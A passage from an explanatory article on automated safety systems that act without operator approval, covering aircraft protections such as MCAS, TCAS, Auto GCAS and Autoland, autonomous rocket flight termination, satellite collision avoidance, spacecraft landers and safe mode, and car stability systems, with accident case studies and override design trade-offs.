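4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the current average once without comparing it with the third value.

These rules correctly handled a single spike or a permanent error, but they failed if one short spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when it ended. On Flight 72 the true angle of attack was 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6, so the computers accepted an average of about 26 degrees. Two protections against a high angle of attack then together moved the elevators by 10 degrees.

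The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other and ran software written by separate teams. But both teams had worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same flaw. The channels disagreed only because they sampled the data at slightly different moments. That disagreement stopped the first computer from controlling the elevators, and the computer that replaced it then accepted another false value and caused the second dive.

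Other parts of the design limited the error's effects. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high for two seconds, and the computers would have rejected any spike longer than one second. In simulations that began just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude. The incident was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus afterward rewrote the rules for processing the data.

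Airbus had also foreseen that if two sensors gave similar wrong values, the computers would reject the correct one, but it judged this "extremely improbable". It happened in November 2014 to a Lufthansa A321, a smaller Airbus, when two sensor vanes froze during a climb out of Bilbao. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent, and they had to keep pulling back on the stick until they disabled the protection by switching off an air data unit.

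### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) usually leaves the flying to the pilots but tells them what to do. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each could reach its closest point:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots close a quarter of a nautical mile every second. Above 20,000 feet, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gives its first warning 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 miles apart. The crews are then meant to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, or 8.75 miles, if the aircraft are also likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb, climb".

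Dividing distance by closing speed works badly for aircraft that drift together slowly. Two aircraft a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have three minutes left by this measure, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore adjusts the calculation for short distances. The Flight Safety Foundation gives a maximum closing speed of 1,200 knots for TCAS and a required surveillance range of 14 miles. Aircraft closing at that speed cover 14 miles in 42 seconds, which is enough time for the advisory but not for the full early warning.

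TCAS chooses a direction by predicting the vertical separation that climbing and descending would each produce. FAA slides from 2024 give a target of 300 to 700 feet. If both directions would achieve it, TCAS chooses the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. The two aircraft's computers exchange their choices so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both pick the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses makes one of them switch.

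Crews should start the climb or descent within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At that rate an aircraft moves 750 feet in thirty seconds, so one crew alone can usually achieve the needed separation. If the gap is not growing fast enough, TCAS can raise the commanded rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

### Überlingen: two sources of orders

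On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing courses. The controller in Zurich was working alone because a colleague was resting, and was moving between two screens ten feet apart. Technicians had taken the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system out of service for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to phone Zurich three times but couldn't get through.

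| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: climb. The crew descends | TCAS: descend. The crew obeys | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the order |
| 22 | | TCAS: descend faster | |
| 19 | | | Says the traffic is on the Tupolev's right, when it is on the left |
| 13 | | Reports its TCAS descent | Busy at the other screen |
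| 8 | TCAS: climb faster | | |

The Tupolev's copilot objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied, "He is guiding us down." The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. Under the TCAS plan, the aircraft would have separated if the Tupolev had climbed. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing would have been about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev when their paths crossed if it had stayed level. But the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who did not know what advisory either crew had received. The Boeing's pilot had reacted well. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's official inquiry, he switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the advisory and reached the required rate of descent 12 seconds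 later.

The Tupolev crew had reasons to follow the controller. Their manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described it as a backup to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow advisories. BFU listed these contradictory instructions among the systemic causes, along with the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night. In January 2001, a Japan Airlines 747 crew had also followed the controller instead of TCAS, and avoided a DC-10 only by an abrupt dive that seriously injured nine people.

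The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, then changed its procedures, telling pilots from 27 November 2003 to follow a resolution advisory and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) repeats that pilots must obey immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise. Experts also improved the software so that version 7.1, published in 2008, can reverse its advice in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or both descending, as they were over Überlingen.

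### From advice to automatic flight

Pilots still make mistakes even when the rule is clear. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an A319 pilot who heard "adjust vertical speed" and climbed much faster, although the instruction meant to slow the climb. Version 7.1 replaced those words with "level off", as an FAA booklet explains. OPSGROUP, a network for people who plan and fly international flights, said a later Eurocontrol report on pilots' responses was not "pretty".

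One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021) lists an Airbus function that does this, first certified on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft automatically follows the TCAS instruction to climb or descend. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director displays the manoeuvre instead. With the autopilot flying, the pilot moves from in the loop to on the loop, supervising the manoeuvre and still able to disconnect the autopilot. This removes slow and mistaken reactions, but it would not have saved the Tupolev if the crew had already taken over to follow the controller.

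Newer aircraft may carry ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS Xa, engineers assigned penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of advice, and a computer worked out in advance which advice would have the lowest expected penalty in each situation. In flight, the system looks up that advice in a table. The penalties form a cost function, but the resulting choices are fixed before the flight and engineers can test them. The European Commission (2025) accepts either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1 on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers.

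Katz (2025) shows that the rate of mid-air collisions has fallen as jet traffic has grown, though better radar and air traffic control contributed to this as well as TCAS. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is not transmitting, so it gave no warning before a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil in 2006. It also gives no instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground, because descending could cause a crash. In January 2025, an airliner's crew approaching Washington got a traffic warning about 20 seconds before colliding with an Army helicopter at roughly 300 feet, but no instruction to climb or descend.

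### Auto GCAS: pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted or are concentrating on a target. Fainting can happen in a tight turn, which can drain blood from the brain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, and estimates that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 per cent of those. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the company, NASA and the Air Force developed the system over nearly three decades, and flight tests on an F-16 began in 2009.

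The system tracks the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and stores a digital map of the terrain. Many times a second, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with the highest ground nearby. It performs the manoeuvre only when the path's margin above the ground is about to disappear, and then returns control to the pilot.

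For example, suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second and needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright. It loses 125 metres of height each second, so it loses about 190 metres during the roll. It then pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal load, which curves its path with a radius of about 1,600 metres, and it loses another 210 metres. The recovery takes about 400 metres in total, so the system must act at that height plus its margin. If the aircraft kept diving from 400 metres, it would hit the ground in 3.2 seconds.

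Triggering three seconds earlier would add safety, but at 775 metres a pilot practising a ground attack may still be diving on purpose. Pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting such dives. The designers therefore ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. Waiting also makes the trigger more reliable, because a pilot who is still diving by then is very likely unconscious or unaware of the ground.

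Host explains in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that pilots get a prompt before the system acts. They can also override it, but they don't have to do anything for it to rescue them. Air & Space Forces Magazine described an early case in which an allied pilot fainted during a training manoeuvre and the F-16 rolled upright and recovered by itself.

The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, with two people aboard one of the jets. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave this count at a conference while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Sponsored material in Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) reported nine aircraft saved by August 2020. That makes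 nine in the first six years and three in the next six, which is too few to show a trend.

The count comes from the manufacturer and does not include aircraft that crashed despite having the system. But individual saves are fairly convincing, because the recorders can show that an aircraft was diving and nobody was pulling on the stick. The U.S. Navy has accepted the case for the system and will install it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

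### MCAS: one sensor and a second chance to dive

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produced extra lift that pushed the nose up and made the control column feel too light. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

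In the first design, MCAS activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that MCAS was also needed at low speeds, where the g-force would be normal, so Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. A single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger a much stronger response. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

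MCAS could also act repeatedly. When a pilot raised the nose with the thumb switches on the control column, it stopped, waited five seconds and started again if the sensor still showed a high angle. A pilot who corrected only part of the movement therefore began the next cycle closer to a dive. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS because it would have prevented the system from working. The remaining override was a pair of cutout switches between the pilots, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

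Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it should not, pilots would treat the fault as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for, and respond in about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. A US House of Representatives committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

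Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted MCAS activation had not included the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high from the start. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. When the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

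The same aircraft had developed the same fault the previous evening. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually used the cutout switches and landed safely. The override could work, but the pilots had to find it without knowing which system they were overriding. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, and pilots at many airlines first heard of it after the crash.

By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, pilots had a bulletin that described the symptoms and the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The crew used the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. But the aircraft was flying very fast with the stabiliser still pushing its nose down, and they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser when the motor is off. They had also left the engines at high thrust, which made the wheel harder to turn. From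 the recorded data, they appear to have reconnected the motor. MCAS acted again, and all 157 people aboard died less than 30 seconds later. Knowing about the switches was not enough, because the crew had to use them before the forces on the tail grew too large.

Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because two readings alone don't show which is right. It can stay off because the aircraft remains flyable without it. European regulators also asked Boeing for a third estimate of the angle, calculated from other instruments. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Airlines also had to give their pilots simulator training.

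### Landing when the pilot cannot

Emergency systems can now take over the rest of a flight. Garmin's Autoland, for small aircraft, first received FAA approval in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on the weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, then flies there, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and stops the engines. Unlike the automatic landings airliners make in fog, it needs no radio beams from the runway and no trained crew. A pilot can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

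Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver after the aircraft had lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reported Garmin's statement confirming the event. According to King Air Magazine, the aircraft dated from 1984 and a workshop had added Autoland only that February.

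Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Autoland had started by itself, and they decided to leave it on. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that they preferred to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. Early reports had suggested that the pilot had collapsed, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

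The flight was good evidence that the system can choose an airport and land in a real emergency, but the pilots could have intervened if it had gone wrong. The system automatically radioed that a pilot was incapacitated, which was untrue but did no harm in this case because controllers cleared other traffic out of the way. Airbus tested a similar idea for airliners in 2023, flying an A350 that could divert and land if its crew stopped responding.

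### Why some of these systems worked

| System | What triggers it | How the pilot stops it | Result of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus stall protection | A high angle, checked across three sensors | Disabling air data units, since the stick is not enough | A sudden drop |
| TCAS | Another aircraft's transponder replies | Not following it, or disconnecting the autopilot | A few hundred feet up or down |
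| Auto GCAS | A predicted recovery path that nearly touches the ground | An override on the stick | An unwanted climb |
| Original MCAS | A high angle from one sensor | Two cutout switches | Repeated dives, often near the ground |
| Garmin Autoland | A button, or a pilot who does not respond | Disconnecting the autopilot | An unplanned landing |

Sensor redundancy would probably have prevented both MCAS crashes, because in each case the second sensor was giving a sensible reading. But redundancy alone is not enough. Qantas 72 had two good sensors, but its computers had a flaw in how they used the readings. On the Lufthansa A321, two faulty sensors agreed with each other.

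A narrow trigger limits how often a false reading can activate a system. Auto GCAS acts only in the last moments of a dive, and the Airbus protection has a delay near the ground. When Boeing widened the MCAS trigger by dropping the g-force condition, it also gave the system more control over the aircraft but did not add the second sensor.

A system that is easier to override is not always safer. TCAS was the easiest system to override, and the Tupolev crew's decision to do so led to the collision over Überlingen. The Qantas captain had no effective override for two seconds, yet the aircraft recovered. An override helps when the pilot has better information than the machine and enough time to use it. The Lion Air captain correctly sensed that the nose should not be going down but did not know which system was causing it. The Tupolev crew understood the TCAS command but had conflicting instructions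 about whether to obey it.

The direction of a false response may matter as much as any of these factors. An unnecessary climb usually leaves the crew more time to find the fault, whereas a dive at low altitude uses up that time. Designers can accept a less certain trigger for a response that is easy to undo, but they need much stronger evidence before letting software put an aircraft into a dive.

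## What do rockets and spacecraft decide with nobody able to step in?

Aircraft designers usually leave the pilot some way to stop an automatic action, but rocket builders have removed the human veto over destroying a rocket that strays off course. Large satellite fleets avoid collisions without anyone approving each move, and a probe landing on Mars is too far away for anyone on Earth to intervene.

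### Destroying a stray rocket

A flight termination system protects people on the ground from a failing rocket by rupturing its propellant tanks with explosive charges or shutting down its engines. For decades, a range safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track and sent the destruct command by radio. An officer at Wallops in Virginia did this in October 2014, destroying a failing cargo rocket before it hit the ground, according to Defense Daily.

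An autonomous system moves the decision to end a flight onto the rocket itself. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (2019) describes a unit weighing under three pounds that takes its position from satellite navigation receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The inertial sensors still work when interference blocks satellite signals, but they become less accurate over time. Processors compare the readings with rules that engineers loaded before launch, and the unit ends the flight if the rocket breaks one. People still clear the area, check the weather and confirm that they have loaded the right rules.

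Many of the rules concern the impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance for launch companies, covers several kinds:

| Rule | When the system ends the flight |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The impact point crosses a line that planners drew before launch |
| Gate | The rocket is about to pass over a populated coast, and a critical reading is outside its expected range |
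| Erratic motion | The rocket spins or swings too much, or its impact point stops advancing |
| Data loss | Position data disappear and a countdown reaches zero |

The data-loss rule is the most awkward, because a rocket that sends no data may still be flying well. The countdown that starts when data stops has to last longer than ordinary dropouts but end before the rocket could reach a forbidden area. In May 2017, safety officers in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because misconfigured ground equipment had lost the rocket's data, although the rocket was working properly. An onboard unit does not need that radio link, but its sensors can still fail.

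The FAA also says that ending a flight must never put the public at more risk than letting it continue. In January 2018, an Ariane 5 took off in the wrong direction because of an input error, although the rocket was working. Under the FAA's approach, such a flight may continue as long as its new path is safe enough for people below.

### Why the officer went

Reaction time was one reason. The FAA says the officer's decision usually causes the largest delay in the system, and takes longer if the rocket looked normal until it failed. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer has about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. NASA estimates that removing the officer saves three to five seconds. If the impact point is moving at 5 kilometres per second, a four-second delay shifts it by 20 kilometres, so planners have to draw the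 boundary that much further from a town. Without the delay, they can give the rocket more room before destroying it.

The other reasons were cost and launch rate. Ground crews once needed days to set up the radars and command stations for a single rocket. With a unit on each vehicle, several boosters can fly back and land at the same time. The US Space Force credited the automated system with allowing three Falcon 9 launches within 11 days in 2021, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force*.

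In April 2006, NASA tested an early autonomous flight termination system, which decides whether to destroy a rocket in flight, on a small research rocket, with two processors running different rules. SpaceX's Falcon 9 switched to an autonomous system in 2017. Rocket Lab followed in December 2019, after flights on which the unit ran but could not destroy the rocket, and was then one of only three US launch companies using one, according to SatNews' *A First for Rocket Lab with their Recent Running Out Of Fingers* (2019). The US military planned to make all launches from its ranges autonomous by October 2025. That December, Marzolf (2025), a systems engineer at Colorado State University, called the systems standard equipment in space launches.

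Officers could also destroy a rocket that was "obviously erratic", a rule that let them act on failures nobody had foreseen. The FAA calls this rule an important precaution but considers numerical rules far more reliable for failures that engineers can predict.

### Safeguards against a false trigger

The unit must be 99.9 per cent reliable, and its designers must show this with 95 per cent confidence. Showing it by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful trials in a row. Developers ran only hundreds of mandatory tests, so much of the confidence has to come from analysis and tests of individual parts.

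Adding a second unit makes the charges more likely to fire when they should, but also when they shouldn't. Suppose each of two independent units has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to fire and the same chance of firing by mistake, and either can destroy the rocket. Both would fail to fire only once in a million flights, but at least one would fire by mistake about once in 500.

When a rocket carries people, NASA (2023) wants each unit of its flight termination system to have internal protection against false firing. No two faults together may set off the charges, and the system should arm them only when it is about to fire. By contrast, some unrecoverable software errors can lead the system on an uncrewed rocket to destroy it. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), the system on a crewed flight may also have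 to delay the explosion until the capsule has escaped, and designers must consider a human override.

The best-known failure came on the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023. Aerospace America reported that as the rocket tumbled, the system automatically issued the destruct command and the charges went off, but the vehicle did not break up at once. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the delay at about 40 seconds. The software had correctly issued the command, but the explosives were too weak to destroy the rocket promptly.

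In March 2024, the autonomous system on Japan's Kairos rocket destroyed the vehicle five seconds after lift-off. The rocket's builder, Space One, found that the thrust had been a few per cent below the prediction engineers had used to set the system's limits. The system had correctly enforced a badly chosen limit, and nobody could correct it in those five seconds.

### How satellites avoid collisions

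A satellite that moves unnecessarily wastes only a little fuel, so operators can let it act on a far less certain warning. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, of which there were more than 10,000 by June 2026, move when the calculated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. The probability depends on how close two objects are expected to pass and how uncertain their positions are.

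Hejduk, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, describe the steps:

1. About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. If it is going to drift out of its assigned box in orbit, it plans a small manoeuvre to stay inside.
3. It checks the planned path against data on nearby objects. A US Space Force unit produced these data every eight hours, covering a wide area so that the satellite could also check alternative paths.
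4. If the risk is too high, it changes the plan until it finds a safe one.
5. It sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

Within 12 hours of a planned manoeuvre, only the collision-avoidance software may change it. According to SpaceX's *Satellite Operators*, the company publishes predicted paths for the next 72 hours three times a day and has staff on call around the clock. These staff do not approve each manoeuvre.

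Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, about one every 76 seconds, up from 144,404 in the six months to May 2025. The fleet grew in between, and de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX has also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring over time, which makes the counts hard to compare.

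Most of these manoeuvres were unnecessary in hindsight. Even at the industry threshold, 9,999 in 10,000 such encounters would end safely without a manoeuvre. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs a space safety association, says in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and using up fuel. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor, worries about the small risks that remain, which he estimates at one in a million per manoeuvre. At that rate, a million manoeuvres would leave one collision on average. His estimate looks high for Starlink, whose satellites should move again if the risk is still above 3 in 10 million. But even at that level, a million encounters would carry a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision.

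The calculation also misses manoeuvres that other operators have not announced. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another operator's satellite. Five hours beforehand, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 metres. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, cameras that Starlink satellites use to navigate by the stars detected the change, and the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour. SpaceX suggests that waiting for human approval might have prevented such a quick response. Five hours seems long enough for someone to approve one manoeuvre, and many organisations rely on on-call analysts, according to the German Aerospace Center's page *Collision avoidance*. The stronger argument for automation is that no analyst could properly review a new case every 76 seconds.

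### When both satellites move

If two operators each respond to the same warning, their satellites may move into each other's path. Airliners avoid this because their TCAS computers exchange their chosen maneuvers. Satellites with different owners usually have no such link, so their operators have often had to agree by phone or email on who moves.

In September 2019, the risk of a collision between the European Space Agency's (ESA) Aeolus satellite and one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites rose to about 1 in 1,000. A fault in SpaceX's paging system hid the warning from its staff, and no rule determined who should move, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. ESA moved Aeolus. In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would hold their course, as Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* (2021) reported.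 NASA must also share its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead.

That works when one side can commit to its path a day in advance. Two automated fleets that both change their plans at short notice could still collide, even if only one is responsible for avoidance, because the other might make a routine adjustment at the wrong moment. Hejduk and colleagues considered accepting whichever plan arrived first and requiring later plans to avoid it. But that would penalise operators who update their predictions often, and others could shift the work of avoidance onto them by updating less. The researchers also doubted that countries would let a central authority command their satellites.

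Satellite operators can use a shared board to claim or refuse responsibility for handling a close approach between their satellites. If one claims it, the other should keep to its published path. If one refuses, perhaps because its satellite cannot move, the other knows to act. NASA says that in a trial with Starlink, one of its four small Starling satellites took responsibility through such a service, then planned and flew the manoeuvre by itself.

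The scheme depends on operators sharing accurate plans. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither plans nor contact details, and that some published paths are physically impossible. SpaceX has an interest in stricter rules for its rivals, but any of these arrangements would fail if the data were bad. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened its own tracking and screening service to other operators for free in August 2026.

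### Landing on another planet

When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, its radio signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, while the descent took seven. By the time controllers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for about four minutes.

Engineers had therefore programmed the whole descent in advance as a series of triggered responses and feedback loops. Small thrusters steered the capsule through the upper atmosphere. The parachute opened at a chosen distance from the target, and the heat shield then dropped away so that a radar could measure height and speed. A camera photographed the ground, and the computer matched the pictures to a map made from orbit, on which engineers had marked the dangerous areas. The computer then picked the safest spot within reach. A rocket-powered stage lowered the rover on cables and cut them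 once the rover was on the ground.

A wrong reading can ruin such a sequence within seconds. In October 2016, Europe's Schiaparelli lander swung so hard under its parachute that a rotation sensor stayed at its maximum for about a second. The computer used that reading to calculate the lander's height and got a result below the surface of Mars. It released the parachute, fired the braking engines for three seconds and began its post-landing tasks, although the lander was still 3.7 kilometres up.

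A Japanese company's lunar lander, Hakuto-R, crashed in April 2023 after its software rejected a correct height reading. The measured height jumped by about 3 kilometres as the lander passed over a crater's edge, and the software treated the jump as a sensor fault. The lander slowed almost to a stop 5 kilometres above the ground, ran out of fuel and fell. A check that rejected impossible heights might have saved Schiaparelli, but the Hakuto-R crash shows that such a check also depends on accurate information about the terrain.

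### Safe mode

For most of a mission, a spacecraft can stop and wait, which a lander cannot do. Its fault protection software looks for problems such as low battery voltage, overheating or a loss of orientation, and tries prepared remedies such as switching to a backup computer. If these fail, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It suspends its planned work, turns off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun and listens for instructions from Earth.

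Automatic responses to faults can cause trouble if one triggers another. In *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, McDonald and Lightsey draw on two small missions to recommend explicit rules for handling interactions between faults and a simple set of operating modes. They also discuss a low-voltage cutoff, which disconnects equipment before it drains the battery.

On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons was due to fly past Pluto, an overloaded computer put the spacecraft into safe mode. A message and its reply took about nine hours, and engineers needed three days to restore normal operations. They could take that long because the spacecraft was coasting and would reach Pluto anyway. During the flyby, a three-day wait would have lost most of the observations, so engineers had programmed the spacecraft to correct any faults it could and carry on.

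Safe mode works as a fallback because a coasting spacecraft needs almost no control to stay on its path. A missile defence that shuts down and waits for help leaves its ship exposed to an incoming missile, and a car that stops in a busy lane may be hit from behind. Waiting is also dangerous when a crewed spacecraft loses air or cooling, so a NASA software handbook calls for these craft to keep critical functions running after a fault without help from mission control.

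## What does a car do without asking its driver?

A modern car can brake, steer and cut engine power without a command from the driver. Five systems do most of this. Anti-lock brakes, the fastest, act within hundredths of a second, while adaptive cruise control and lane keeping may run for hours. Drivers have far less training than a ship's crew or an airline pilot, and few know the rules their cars follow.

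| System | What it senses | What it does | Timing | How the driver can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | The speed of each wheel | Eases a brake when its wheel is about to lock | Many times a second | Only by easing off the pedal |
| Stability control | Steering angle, wheel speeds, rate of turn | Brakes single wheels when the car does not turn as steered | Within a fraction of a second | Often with a button |
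| Emergency braking | The gap to an obstacle and the closing speed | Brakes when a crash is close | The last second or two | In many cars, by accelerating or steering |
| Adaptive cruise control | The distance and speed of the car ahead | Holds a speed or a following gap | Continuous, over seconds | By braking or switching it off |
| Lane keeping | Painted lane markings | Steers back from the edge of the lane | About a second before crossing a line | By turning the wheel or switching it off |

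### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

A braked tyre grips best when it turns slightly slower than the road passes beneath it. If a car is moving at 20 metres per second and the tread at 17, engineers call this 15 per cent slip, which is close to the best value on dry tarmac. A locked wheel has 100 per cent slip. It grips less, and it no longer steers because friction on a sliding tyre acts only against the direction of the slide.

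Anti-lock brakes detect when a wheel is slowing faster than the car could. The controller releases some of the pressure in that wheel's brake until the wheel speeds up, then restores it. The cycle repeats ten or more times a second, and the driver feels the pedal pulse. The driver still chooses when to brake, and the system only limits how hard each wheel brakes. On gravel or deep snow, it can lengthen the stop because it keeps the wheels from locking and digging in.

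Stability control uses the same brakes to turn the car. It takes the angle of the steering wheel as a measure of where the driver wants to go, and calculates how quickly the car ought to be turning:

intended rate of turn ≈ v × δ ÷ [L × (1 + v²/c²)]

Here v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians and L the distance between the front and rear axles. The constant c describes how much the car's response to steering weakens at high speed. For a car with L = 2.7 metres and c = 25 metres per second, travelling at 20 metres per second with its front wheels turned 3 degrees, the formula gives 13.5 degrees per second.

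A rotation sensor measures the actual rate. Suppose the car is in a left-hand bend. If the sensor reads 20 degrees per second, the tail is sliding outwards, so the computer brakes the right front wheel, and the drag on that side pulls the nose back to the right. If the sensor reads only 8, the car is ploughing straight on, so the computer brakes the left rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. The computer can also cut the engine's power, but neither braking nor cutting power creates grip. On ice that allows a sideways acceleration of only 2 metres per second every second, a car at this speed can turn at no more than about 6 degrees per second.

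The steering wheel is usually a good guide to what the driver intends, but not always. If a driver freezes with the wheel straight as the road bends, the system will help the car go straight. A driver stuck in snow may want the wheels to spin, which is one reason many cars have a button that reduces or disables the system until the car is next started.

The evidence for stability control is much stronger than for anti-lock brakes. In 2009, statisticians at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced car crashes by about 6 per cent, but found no clear effect on deaths. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared models that had stability control as standard with nearly identical earlier models that did not. In a 2010 update, Farmer estimated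 that it reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 49 per cent and fatal multi-vehicle crashes by 20 per cent. Every car of the later model had the system, so the result does not depend on careful buyers choosing it as an option. The United States has required stability control on new cars since the 2012 model year.

### Emergency braking and time to collision

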